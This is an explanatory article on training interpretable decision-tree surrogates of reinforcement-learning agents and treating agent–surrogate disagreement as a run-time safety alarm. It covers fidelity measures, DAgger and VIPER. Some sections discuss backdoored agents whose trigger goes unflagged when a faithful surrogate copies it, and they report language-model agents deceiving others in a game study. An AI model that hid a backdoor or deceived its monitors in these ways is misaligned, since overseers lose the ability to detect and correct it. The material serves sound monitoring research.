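# Disagreement between an AI agent and its interpretable surrogate as a safety signal

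## Agents, surrogates and the meaning of a disagreement

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. The rule by which it chooses is its policy. In most capable agents the policy is a neural network, and nobody can read the rule off the network's many numerical weights. One response is to train a second, simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the agent. The surrogate takes a form that people can inspect, such as a decision tree, and picks the same action as the agent in most situations. The situations where the two differ might reveal something about the agent's safety, or only the limits of the surrogate. The question matters in practice because running a small tree beside a large network takes almost no extra computation, so disagreement would be an easy warning sign to monitor if it were reliable.

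### A drone on a grid

Much of the work on surrogates concerns agents that learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) studied teams of simulated drones that search for three stationary targets on a 20-by-20 grid. The state is everything that affects what happens next: the drones' positions, the remaining targets and the messages the drones have exchanged. Each drone has five actions (stay, up, down, left, right). The reward is +10 for each target, +100 for finding all three, −1 for a collision and −0.01 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. A drone acts on a partial observation, not the full state, but writers in the field often call both the "state".

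What counts is the reward over a whole episode, not the next reward alone. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, give the standard goal of reinforcement learning, which is to find the policy with the largest expected total of rewards, later ones discounted:

$$\text{expected return} = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right]$$

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the second and so on, and γ is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state, V(s), is the same expected sum starting from s. The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected sum if the agent takes action a in s and then follows its policy.

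For example, suppose γ = 0.99, there is only one target to count, and a drone captures it by entering its cell. If the target is in the next cell to the right, moving right earns 10 − 0.01 = 9.99 at once. Waiting a step and then moving right is worth −0.01 + 0.99 × 9.99, or about 9.88. Going up first and then around to the target takes two extra steps and is worth about 9.77. If the agent moves right where its surrogate would go up, the value gap between their actions is therefore about 0.22. These values are only as sensible as the rewards used to calculate them. With a collision penalty of one point, a drone that hits another on its way to a target still earns a large net reward.

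### Why imitate a network with a tree

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) chose decision trees because they can represent complicated policies and have a structure that software can check efficiently. For the video game Pong, the researchers computed how far the input could shift before the chosen action changed. This took just under three seconds per starting state for their tree. A leading verification tool, applied to a neural network for the same game, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the five states and ran for an hour on the fifth without finishing.

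Engineers produce the tree by distillation. They run the agent, record the states it encounters and the action it takes in each, and fit the simpler model to those pairs. Some ways of choosing the pairs work better than others. Qian and colleagues compared trees with linear and logistic regression on several games, and the trees generally did best.

An invented tree for one of the drones, with four splits, could look like this:

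```
Is the nearest target to the right?
├─ yes: Is another drone in the next cell to the right?
│       ├─ yes: UP
│       └─ no:  RIGHT
└─ no:  Is the nearest target to the left?
        ├─ yes: LEFT
        └─ no:  Is the nearest target above?
                ├─ yes: UP
                └─ no:  DOWN
```

A reader can trace any choice from top to bottom and spot faults without running anything. This tree has no rule for a drone on the left, and none of its branches ends in "stay".

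Real trees are often harder to read. Bastani and colleagues got a perfect score on cart-pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, from a tree with a single question. But the drone trees of Farooq and Iqbal contain about 1,800 questions each, which is too many to read in full, so they suggest that auditors extract the 8 to 15 nodes on the paths that lead to likely collisions.

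### Fidelity, the fidelity gap and disagreement states

Fidelity is the share of states, under a stated distribution, in which surrogate and agent choose the same action. Write π for the agent's policy, π̂ for the surrogate's, and s₁ to sₙ for a set of test states:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{\pi}(s_i) = \pi(s_i)\right]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the two actions match and 0 otherwise. The fidelity gap is 1 − F. A disagreement state is any state s in which π̂(s) ≠ π(s). Amitai and Amir (2021) use this definition in *I Don't Think So* to compare any two agents.

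The definition mentions a distribution because it has to specify where the test states come from. The state distribution is how often a policy meets each state when it controls the agent. A drone that flies well is seldom close to a crash, so near-crashes hardly affect the tree's fidelity score, however badly the tree handles them. The plain count is the usual starting point, though other measures weight states by what is at stake.

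For teams of five drones, Farooq and Iqbal report a fidelity of 97.9% on 20,000 state-action pairs held out of the tree's training. The remaining 2.1% amounts to about 21 disagreements over a mission that runs its full 200 steps, with each drone choosing an action at every step.

### Three forms of the hypothesis

The idea that disagreement is a warning comes in three forms, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

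One version of this idea is that disagreement marks a novel state, unlike anything in the training data of the agent or its surrogate. Distillation trains the surrogate to match the agent only where there are data, so one would expect the two to diverge elsewhere.

Another view is that disagreement marks a risky state, in which the agent's action is likely to end badly. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016) contains an early version of this idea. Its system, SafeDAgger, includes a "safety policy" that predicts whether a car's learned policy is about to deviate from a reference policy, and it uses the learned policy only where it predicts no deviation. The reference policy is the expert that the car is supposed to imitate, whereas a surrogate is only a simplified copy of the agent being checked, so its disagreement is much weaker evidence that the agent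 is wrong.

A situation can also be risky without being novel. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, describe tasks such as placing an object on a shelf without disturbing the objects around it. A robot may have met such a situation many times and still fail because the task demands precision.

The most ambitious form of the claim is that disagreement exposes deceptive behaviour. Suppose an agent acts one way in ordinary conditions and another way when some hidden condition holds. A tree distilled from the ordinary behaviour would still predict the ordinary action, and the mismatch would reveal the switch. This works only if deception is rare or absent in the distillation data. But in *Four Bridges* (2026), a study of a game in which one language-model agent knows which room is deadly, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 behaved deceptively in every run where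 they had that knowledge. A faithful surrogate of any of them would reproduce the deception and raise no alarm. Grok 4.6 most often deceived by staying silent or by endorsing a plan that put another agent in the deadly room, and honest agents also often stay silent.

### The ordinary explanations

Against all three forms stands a list of duller causes.

The tree may disagree with the agent because it is too small. For the same agent, Farooq and Iqbal's trees reached 91.2% fidelity when limited to a depth of 10 questions, 97.9% at depth 15 and 98.3% at depth 20. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) reports a similar effect among image classifiers, where small networks failed to mimic the largest ones.

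The tree may lack a feature that the agent uses, which can matter far more than the tree's size. With only the drones' raw observations as input, trees of depth 15 reached 78.2% agreement with the agent. Adding features for distances and positions raised that to 89.4%, adding the drones' messages raised it to 94.7%, and adding features about the task raised it to 97.9%. About nine tenths of the original disagreement therefore came from the tree's inputs, not from anything odd in the agent. Sometimes the tree has the information but in an awkward form. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, used a tree to balance a pole. Each question in such a tree tests only one quantity, but the right push depends on the pole's angle and speed together, so they supplied a single feature that combined the two.

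The distillation data may hold too few states of the relevant kind. A competent agent rarely comes close to failing, so a record of its behaviour contains few recoveries. Al-Tamari and Kadour added random noise to the agent's actions to force it into near-failures, so that the data would include its recoveries. This cause differs from novelty, though the two are easy to confuse. A state can be new to the tree but familiar to the agent, which may have crashed thousands of times early in training.

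An agent and its surrogate may disagree in a state where the agent is nearly indifferent between the actions. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, observe that in many tasks the agent's choice of action barely affects the outcome in most states. For example, it matters little whether a car alone on a highway speeds up or slows down slightly. The choice matters a great deal when a vehicle ahead brakes hard, which they call a critical state. Amitai and Amir describe two driving agents that disagree over whether to pass on the left or the right but end up in the same place a few seconds later.

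Imperfect training can also make a surrogate disagree with its agent. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled image classifiers into networks of identical design, which could in principle have matched them exactly. Large discrepancies remained, and the researchers attributed much of the problem to optimisation, since the copies did not fully match the originals even on the data used to train the copies. The study tested neural networks, not trees, but it shows that a model with enough capacity to match another may still fail to copy it closely.

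### Why a bare disagreement settles nothing

A drone is at column 5, row 5, and its nearest target is up and to the right, at column 8, row 8. The four-split tree above chooses right, but the network chooses up. Each row below describes a situation in which this disagreement occurs.

| What is going on | Explanation | What would help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Both routes take six moves and nothing is in the way | Near-indifference | Q-values that are almost equal |
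| A drone two cells to the right is approaching, and the tree asks only about the next cell | Tree too small | A deeper tree that agrees with the network |
| A neighbour has sent word that it is taking the right-hand route, and the tree has no access to messages | Missing feature | A tree with messages that agrees |
| Crowded states like this one are rare in the distillation data but were common in the agent's training | Too few such states | Counts of similar states in both sets of data |
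| The mission began with every drone bunched in one corner, which neither model met in training | Novel state | Distance from both sets of data |
| Another drone is about to enter the cell above, and the network steers into it | Risky state | A simulation of both actions |
| The network goes up whenever one particular message arrives, whatever the cost | Deceptive behaviour | The same state without that message |

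The record is identical in all seven cases and consists of one state and two different actions. Even the extra evidence can mislead. The hidden rule in the last row is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on certain inputs, called triggers. The tree also cannot represent this rule without access to messages. If the distillation data happened to include the trigger, a tree with access to messages might learn the rule and agree with the network. An engineer who investigated no further would then classify the backdoor as a case of missing features.

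A rare hidden behaviour would also be hard to spot among ordinary disagreements. If it occurred once in a hundred missions and always caused a disagreement, it would account for about one disagreement in 2,100, given 21 ordinary disagreements per mission.

A disagreement also does not show which model is at fault. Bastani and colleagues checked a surrogate tree for a simplified Pong and found that the paddle could oscillate and miss when the ball started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not fail in that case, and adding one question at the top of the tree fixed the error.

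The location of disagreements is more informative than their occurrence. Farooq and Iqbal found 68% of their disagreements in crowded areas, with at least three other drones in message range, and only 7% within two cells of another drone. Whether this counts against the risk form depends on how much time the drones spent that close together. The trees went wrong mostly where communication was complicated rather than where drones were close to colliding, but if drones spend 3% of their time within two cells of another, disagreement is still more than twice as common there as elsewhere.

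Agreement can also mislead. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) tested a rule that let a half-trained controller act on a pendulum only when its action was close to an expert's. The rule gave it control in scattered, unfamiliar and often dangerous states, where the two actions were close by chance. Two policies can also choose the same action for different reasons. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated rescue worker whose step to the east fits both a plan to explore every room first and a plan to clear rubble on sight, so only its next move shows which plan it is following.

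### A score before deployment, an alarm during it

Engineers can use the comparison between surrogate and agent in two ways. Before deployment, they can average it over a fixed set of test states to get a fidelity score, which helps them judge whether what they have proved or read in the tree is likely to hold for the network. Farooq and Iqbal use fidelity this way. They state that their safety results assume drones start at random positions across the grid and do not cover clustered or adversarial starts. They advise pairing such checks with monitoring at run time.

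During deployment, disagreement serves as an alarm. The surrogate runs alongside the agent, and the system compares their actions in each state the agent encounters. Bad cases are not averaged with the rest, and someone has to decide what happens when the alarm sounds. Menda and colleagues hand control to the expert, which is possible only when a trusted expert is available. Interpretable models can also serve as monitors without comparing actions. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes state machines learned from the logs of software agents, with an alarm for agents that get stuck in loops. At its strictest setting on one coding agent, it raised no false alarms and caught 11.3% of failures.

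The two uses also require different surrogates. The higher the surrogate's fidelity, the more reliable the score, because whatever holds for the tree is then more likely to hold for the agent. Higher fidelity also reduces false alarms, but it helps the alarm only up to a point, since a surrogate that copied the agent perfectly, including its backdoor, would never disagree with it and so would never trigger the alarm.

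## Building a surrogate whose errors are informative

A disagreement is informative only if the surrogate normally matches the agent in that kind of state. Whether it matches depends on which states engineers collect, how they weight them, which features they give the surrogate, and how large they let the tree grow.

### Plain imitation and its blind spots

The simplest method, behaviour cloning, fits the tree only to a record of the agent's own episodes. Farooq and Iqbal did this for their drones with 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes. They used CART, a standard algorithm that finds the question that best separates the actions, splits the data on it, and repeats this within each part.

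Behaviour cloning has a well-known weakness when the copy takes control, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out to fix. Suppose the copy errs in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits, an episode lasts T steps, and each step costs at most 1. The chance of at least one error in an episode is at most Tε. After that error the copy may be somewhere the expert never went, with no data to guide it, and it may get every remaining step wrong, at a cost of up to T. Writing J for the expected cost of an episode, this gives

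$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Over 200 steps with an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound allows an extra cost of up to 40. If errors did not lead to further errors, the extra cost would be about 0.2.

Ross and colleagues saw this happen in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, they trained a steering policy on a human's laps around a track with no barriers. More laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were all alike and contained no recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., the copy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data had no examples of Mario standing next to one.

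A surrogate that only monitors the agent cannot drift like this, since its choices are never carried out. But it has the same gaps in its training. If the agent ever ended up against an obstacle, the prediction of a surrogate trained on those data would be a guess, and we could learn little about the agent from a disagreement there.

### DAgger: training on the surrogate's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", as a remedy. In the first round, the expert plays and the engineers fit a copy to its choices. In each later round, the copy plays and the expert records the action it would have taken in every state the copy reaches. The engineers add these state-action pairs to the earlier data and fit a new copy. At the end, they keep the copy that does best in validation. On the race track, the copy never fell off the track after 15 rounds of one lap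 each.

The bound on the extra cost becomes uTε, where ε is the error rate in states that the copy itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover at a cost of 2, then u is 2 and the extra cost in the example above is at most 0.4. If one error can ruin the rest of the episode, u is as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before.

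Labelling is tedious for a human expert, but a neural network can quickly return an action for any state. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, distilled roughly 40,000 small policies from neural networks and found that DAgger produced better policies than behaviour cloning on classic control tasks and simulated robots. However, they measured the reward each policy earned when in control, which is different from how well it would work as a monitor.

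Under DAgger, a clumsy surrogate gets into trouble that a skilled agent avoids, so the training data come to include the agent's recoveries. Disagreements in near-failures are then less likely to come from a lack of examples. However, a tree of limited size uses some of its splits on states that the agent may never reach. Disagreement may also become a weaker sign of novelty, because a surrogate trained on a strange state learns to reproduce the agent's action there, even if it is a poor one, and raises no alarm. Qian and colleagues instead fit their surrogates only to states the agent visits, so that the surrogates reflect its actual behaviour.

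### VIPER: weighting states by what a mistake could cost

DAgger treats all errors alike. VIPER, the algorithm that Bastani and colleagues used to build their trees, pays more attention to states where a wrong action could be expensive. It repeats four steps:

1. Let the current tree control the system for M episodes. In the first round, the agent is in control.
2. Label every visited state with the agent's action and add the pairs to the data from earlier rounds.
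3. Draw a new training set from all the data, picking each pair with probability proportional to its state's weight.
4. Fit a new tree to that training set with CART.

After N rounds, VIPER returns the tree that performs best in cross-validation. For Pong the researchers used 80 rounds of 10 episodes. The weight is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a)$$

This is the value of the state if the agent acts as usual, minus its value if the agent takes the worst available action once and then acts as usual.

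When the drone from the previous section has its target in the next cell to the right, moving right is worth 9.99 and the worst move about 9.77, so the weight is 0.22. If another drone is in the cell above, moving up causes a collision, which deducts one point and lowers the worst value to about 8.77. The weight rises to 1.22, and VIPER samples this state between five and six times as often as the first.

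The weight VIPER gives a state depends on how bad the worst action is, not on which mistake the tree is likely to make. If going up means a crash but left and right are equally good, the state gets a high weight even if the tree only confuses left with right. The weight also depends on the agent's value estimates, so if the agent underestimates a danger, VIPER will undersample the states where it arises.

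For agents that have no Q-function, only a probability for each action, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability in place of Q. The weight then reflects how strongly the agent prefers some actions to others, which may not match how serious a mistake would be.

The evidence that weighting helps is mixed. On Pong, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score with VIPER and 7,967 nodes with DAgger. But in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues found that trees of equal size did about equally well on Pong with or without the weights. They suggest that their agent's Q-values may have been poor, or that their trees may have differed too much from VIPER's, since their trees could test two features at once and were limited in number of leaves instead of depth. In the group's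 2025 comparison, the weighted method did best on Atari games.

Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) show the effect of weighting on a surrogate's errors more directly in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*. They distilled an agent that adjusts a wind farm's output in response to electricity prices, fitting one readable model with all states weighted equally and another with more weight on profitable decisions. The two models fit equally well on average, but the weighted one lowered the farm's costs from €0.63 to €0.58 per megawatt in each 15-minute period. The gain is small, but it suggests that weighting moved the errors to states where they cost less. If VIPER has the same effect, its remaining disagreements should fall mostly in low-stakes states, and one in a high-stakes state deserves more attention.

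Teams of agents complicate the procedure because the states one agent meets depend on what the others do. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, tested two versions of VIPER for teams. In the first, one agent's tree takes control while its teammates keep their original networks, which resembles how a monitor for a single agent would operate. The second trains all the trees together and discards training examples that too few of the trees are expected to get right. This improves coordination when the trees run the team, but it would be a poor way to build an alarm, because discarding the examples that are hard to imitate would cause many of the later disagreements.

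### Features and depth

The table below converts the drone study's fidelity scores into disagreements per mission. A team of five drones makes 1,000 choices in a full-length mission, so each percentage point of fidelity lost adds ten disagreements.

| Input to the tree | Maximum depth | Fidelity | Disagreements per full mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | 15 | 78.2% | 218 |
| Plus spatial features | 15 | 89.4% | 106 |
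| Plus communication features | 15 | 94.7% | 53 |
| Plus task features | 15 | 97.9% | 21 |
| All features | 10 | 91.2% | 88 |
| All features | 12 | 95.4% | 46 |
| All features | 20 | 98.3% | 17 |

The raw observation is a list of 14 numbers. Farooq and Iqbal designed 50 candidate features, such as the distance to the nearest target, the messages received from neighbours and the time remaining, and the finished trees used between 32 and 38 of them. Even a tree of depth 10 with all the features disagreed with the agent less than half as often as a tree of depth 15 with raw observations did. The gain credited to each group of features depends partly on the order in which the researchers added the groups, since a later group can only correct disagreements that remain after the earlier ones.

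Combined features, like the one supplied to the pole-balancing tree, also matter in games. In Pong, the distance between two objects is often what counts. When Kohler and colleagues added the differences between pairs of features, their trees matched or beat the agent on six of eight Atari games. Without those differences, no tree came close to the agent, however many questions it contained.

Fidelity also depends on the agent's design. The drones in the table send each other one of 128 discrete messages. Farooq and Iqbal also distilled two teams whose messages were lists of continuous numbers. Fidelity was only 86.3% and 84.7%, or around 140 to 150 disagreements per mission, although the teams were about equally good at the task. An alarm threshold tuned on one kind of agent may therefore be useless on another.

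Extra depth brings diminishing returns. Going from depth 15 to depth 20 raises the number of questions from about 1,800 to about 4,200 and removes only four disagreements per mission.

Pruning a tree can also remove branches that are rarely used but important. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, removed the branches that a policy used least, assuming these mattered least. Some were crucial to the reward, so the researchers had to re-run the policy after each batch of cuts and undo the harmful ones. A branch that handles one state in a thousand adds at most 0.1 percentage points to fidelity. If that branch prevents a crash, removing it causes disagreements where an operator would take them most seriously, even though the error is in the tree.

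### Training states, labels and held-out data

Engineers can also train the surrogate only on difficult states. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled an agent that reroutes electricity through a simulated grid. They kept only states in which at least one power line was above 85% of its limit. This lets a small decision tree concentrate on the decisions that matter, but its disagreements with the agent in calm conditions would mean very little, because it was not trained on them.

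Their agent also sampled its actions from learned probabilities. The researchers recorded three sampled actions for each state, so the same state could appear in the data with conflicting labels. The finished tree matched the agent's most probable action in 78.3% of test states, and its choice was among the agent's top three in 99.9%. In nearly all the disagreements, then, the tree chose the agent's second or third most probable action. A monitor for such an agent should compare the tree's choice with the agent's most probable action, because otherwise random sampling will trigger alarms.

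The tree also outperformed the agent, keeping the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, against 37 for the agent. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the agent was only partly trained and sometimes sampled poor actions, while the tree always chose the same action in the same state. In a case like this, many disagreements may come from the agent's mistakes rather than the surrogate's.

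Some disagreement may remain whatever form the surrogate takes. One way to estimate how much is to train a powerful, unreadable model on the same data, as Bruninx and colleagues did with their wind farm. They measured fit by R², which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a model that always predicts the average action. A tree of depth 3 scored 0.45, their most accurate readable model 0.61, and the unreadable model 0.72. About half of the tree's shortfall from a perfect copy therefore comes from its simplicity. The rest could come from randomness in the agent, missing inputs, or patterns that are hard for any model to learn from those data.

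Engineers need separate test data to measure any of this. Consecutive states in an episode are nearly identical, so if engineers set aside pairs at random, most test states will have a close neighbour in the training set, and fidelity will look better than it is. Setting aside whole episodes avoids this problem; Dmitruka and Freivalds set aside 200 of their 1,004. For a monitor, the agent should also be in control during the test episodes, because the monitor will run on states the agent reaches, not those that a DAgger or VIPER surrogate reaches on its own.

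### Readable in what sense?

A surrogate's features and depth also determine whether anyone can read it. Human studies of readability are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for measurements that could replace them. They use the time a computer takes to choose an action to stand in for how hard it is to work out what the policy does in one state, and the policy's size in bytes to stand in for how hard it is to read the whole policy. They first rewrite every policy as plain Python, with each operation spelled out, so that differences between software libraries don't hide the differences between policies.

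The two measures can rank models differently. Trees choose actions faster than neural networks because each decision uses only one path through the tree. But a small network can be shorter to read in full than a tree with a similar number of parameters. This agrees with earlier studies and arguments about human readers, although neither measure captures whether the features mean anything to a person. Ringer and Tokic, who count leaves instead, concede that a larger tree with clear features may be easier to understand than a smaller one without them.

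By these standards, a drone tree of depth 15 is readable one decision at a time but not as a whole. Each decision involves at most 15 questions, so an operator can see why the tree disagreed with the agent in one state. An auditor who wants to rule out a hidden rule would need to examine the whole tree. Farooq and Iqbal check the full trees with software, which takes 52 minutes for a team of five drones. Milani and colleagues keep their trees readable in full by limiting the depth to 6, which allows at most 63 questions. The drone trees disagreed with the agent 88 times per mission at depth 10, so limiting them to depth 6 would probably produce many more false alarms.

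### Between too weak and too strong

A more accurate copy produces fewer ordinary disagreements that could hide a backdoor. In the earlier example, where the backdoor appears once in a hundred missions, it would account for one disagreement in about 21,800 with the raw-observation tree. With the tree of depth 20, it would account for one in about 1,700, which is still a small share but a much larger one.

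The stronger tree is also more likely to learn the backdoor. A thousand training episodes would contain about ten examples of it. If the trigger is a message in the tree's input and the tree has depth to spare, CART can isolate those examples with a single split, which would be one of thousands in the tree. VIPER makes that split more likely if the triggered states are high-stakes according to the agent's values, because it then copies them into the training set many times.

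A surrogate can also copy an agent's unintended habits. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions are 99.9% correlated, and agents often learn to rely on the paddle's position. Kohler and colleagues found that their distilled program did the same, using the opponent's position in one of its six tests. Comparing actions would not have revealed this flaw, because the program and the agent shared it, but the program was short enough for the researchers to find it by reading. After they replaced the opponent's position with the ball's, the program played well even when the opponent stood still after returning the ball.

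The Pong case also suggests that disagreement could be made more useful by withholding from the surrogate a feature that a sound policy should not need. A tree without access to the opponent's position would have had to follow the ball, so it would probably have agreed with the agent in normal play and disagreed when the opponent stopped moving. But it can be hard to know which features a sound policy does not need. Drones have good reasons to use messages, and a tree without access to them would disagree with the agent over every legitimate use as well as any hidden one.

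Engineers can train several surrogates on the same episodes, with different depths and features, and see which disagreements go away. The disagreements that disappear when the tree gets messages are the ones to check for a message trigger, and there are far fewer of them than in the full list. In the drone study, adding the communication features removed about 53 disagreements per mission.

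## Measuring fidelity so that important disagreements count

The match rate F gives every disagreement the same weight. A tree loses as much fidelity for choosing a different but equally good route as for steering into another drone. Several other measures compare a surrogate with its agent, and they can rank the same two surrogates in opposite orders.

### The main measures

A match rate can be high because the agent is easy to predict. Qian and colleagues recorded one Ms. Pac-Man agent that took the same action in all 173,506 states, so the tree they distilled from it was a single leaf and matched it perfectly. A match rate therefore needs a baseline, such as the score of a rule that always predicts the agent's most common action. If a car goes straight 95% of the time, a surrogate with 96% fidelity has learned little about when the car turns.

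When actions are numbers, such as steering angles, two policies almost never choose exactly the same one. The usual fix is to count a match when the difference is within a tolerance τ:

$$F_\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,|\hat{\pi}(s_i) - \pi(s_i)| \le \tau\,\right]$$

If a surrogate's steering angle counts as correct whenever it is within 2° of the agent's, errors of 3° and 90° count the same. A surrogate that always steers 1.9° too far left scores 100%, although it would soon leave the road. The average signed error would reveal this bias.

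Some agents draw their actions at random from learned probabilities, written π(a|s). A tree can supply probabilities too, from the mix of actions among the training examples in each leaf. One measure of the distance between the two sets is the total variation distance:

$$D(s) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi(a|s) - \hat{\pi}(a|s)\right|$$

D is 0 when the two policies' probabilities are identical and 1 when the policies have no action in common. Suppose the agent goes up with probability 0.51 and right with probability 0.49, and the surrogate reverses these probabilities. Their most probable actions differ, so the match rate counts a disagreement, but D is only 0.02. If the agent goes up with probability 0.95 and the surrogate with probability 0.55, the match rate counts an agreement, but D is 0.40. The weakness of D is that it does not depend on which action gains the probability. Shifting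 0.02 from "up" to an equally good "right" gives the same D as shifting 0.02 to a move that causes a crash.

A fourth approach lets each policy play and compares the results. Write G(π) for the expected total reward of an episode under π. The difference in return is G(π) − G(π̂). It shows how much worse the surrogate would do in the agent's place, but not where the two differ, and two policies can earn the same total by quite different routes. Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made the comparison finer by running both policies from each of m starting states:

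$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(V^{\pi}(s_i) - V^{\hat{\pi}}(s_i)\right)^2}$$

They then divided by the largest absolute value so that tasks with different rewards could share a scale. On a standard task where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, this distance barely changed with the depth of the tree, and the plain match rate was a better guide to how well the tree drove the car.

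Value-weighted loss averages the value gap over the test states:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[V(s_i) - Q(s_i, \hat{\pi}(s_i))\right]$$

Here V and Q are the agent's value estimates. Agreements add nothing to the loss, and neither do disagreements between equally good actions. A disagreement that leads to a crash adds the value lost in the crash. As with VIPER's weights, faults in the agent's value estimates carry over to the loss, and so do faults in the rewards, such as the drones' small penalty for collisions. The problem is worse if training rewarded a hidden harmful behaviour, because the harmful action would then have the highest estimated value and the loss would penalise the surrogate for failing to copy it.

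### Whose states?

All these averages depend on whether the agent or the surrogate is in control when engineers collect the test states. For example, a surrogate like the one that Ross and colleagues saw get stuck in Super Mario Bros. might match the agent in 199 of the 200 states of the agent's typical episode and miss only the 50th action, a jump. Its fidelity on those states would be 99.5%. If the surrogate played instead, it would match the agent for 49 steps, fail to jump, and spend the remaining 150 steps pushing against an obstacle where the agent would jump, so its fidelity on the states it reached itself would be 24.5%.

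Both figures are correct. The first describes how often an alarm would sound while the agent plays, and the second describes how the surrogate would behave as a replacement. If a report gives only one number and doesn't name the policy in control, readers have to guess which it is.

A third choice is to spread test states evenly over a grid. Dahlin and colleagues did this for cart-pole, with cart positions up to 2.4 units either side of the centre. Every episode starts within 0.05 of the centre, and a good controller probably stays nearby, so many of the grid states rarely occur. They suggest that this may be why match rate did not correspond to performance for some of their trees. A grid is useful for testing regions that neither policy visits often enough to sample. But neither a grid score nor a score computed on a reweighted training set, such as VIPER's, predicts how often the two policies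 will disagree in operation.

### A surrogate that agrees 99% of the time and earns nothing

Bastani and colleagues built a small example in which selecting a surrogate by match rate gives the wrong one. It can be pictured as a corridor, and the version here lasts 300 steps.

The agent starts in cell 0, with 99 cells on either side. From cell −98, one cell short of the left end, it can move down to reach a prize of 300. The right end, cell 99, holds a prize of 299.5, and the left end holds nothing. The episode ends when the agent reaches a prize or the left end, or tries an unavailable move. The agent walks left for 98 steps, moves down and collects 300.

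One surrogate always goes left. It agrees with the agent in 99 of the 100 cells it passes through. It disagrees only in cell −98, where it walks past the way down, and it then reaches the dead end and earns nothing. A second surrogate always goes right and earns 299.5, but it agrees with the agent only in the last cell. In each of the first 99 cells the agent would turn back, because even from cell 98 there is still time to reach the larger prize.

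| Score | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate on the surrogate's own states | 99% | 1% |
| Match rate on the agent's states | 99% | 0% |
| Return (the agent earns 300) | 0 | 299.5 |
| Sum of value gaps on the surrogate's own states | 300 | 0.5 |
| Sum of value gaps on the agent's states | 300 | 0 |
| Sum of VIPER's training weights over disagreements, own states | 300 | 29,700 |

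Changing whose states are sampled does not help the match rate here, and neither does a stricter threshold. Bastani and colleagues prove that as the corridor and the time limit grow together, the always-left surrogate's mismatch shrinks towards zero, even though it still loses everything. The surrogate can therefore pass any fidelity threshold below 100% if the corridor is long enough.

### Why value gaps add up to the lost return

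The fourth row of the table exactly equals the shortfall in return (300 − 0 and 300 − 299.5). This equality holds beyond this example, and the proof is short.

Let the surrogate play an episode of T steps, visiting states s₀, s₁ and so on and collecting rewards r₀, r₁ and so on. Write V_t(s) for what the agent would earn from state s with T − t steps left. The value of the surrogate's action at step t is the reward it collects now plus, on average, the agent's value in the next state. The value gap at step t is therefore, on average, V_t(s_t) − r_t − V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}). Adding up the gaps over the episode gives

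$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[V_t(s_t) - r_t - V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\right] = V_0(s_0) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t$$

Each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the value at the end of the episode is zero. What remains is the agent's expected return minus the rewards that the surrogate collected. Averaged over episodes, this is

$$G(\pi) - G(\hat{\pi}) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(V_t(s_t) - Q_t(s_t, \hat{\pi}(s_t))\Big)\right]$$

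In the corridor, the always-left surrogate has a single gap, of 300, in cell −98. The always-right surrogate disagrees with the agent 98 times without losing any reward, because the agent could still turn round and collect the larger prize. It loses 0.5 at cell 98, where moving right commits the agent to the smaller prize.

The subscript on the expectation matters because the identity holds on states that the surrogate reaches. On the agent's states, a value gap measures the value lost by taking the surrogate's action once and then handing control back to the agent. The sum for the always-right surrogate is then 0, not 0.5, because the agent never gets near cell 98. The two measures can differ by much more. In the Super Mario case, an agent that took over straight after the missed jump might lose a second or two, while the surrogate left to itself loses the rest of the level. For an alarm,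 the single-step measure is usually the relevant one, because the question is how much this one disagreement matters.

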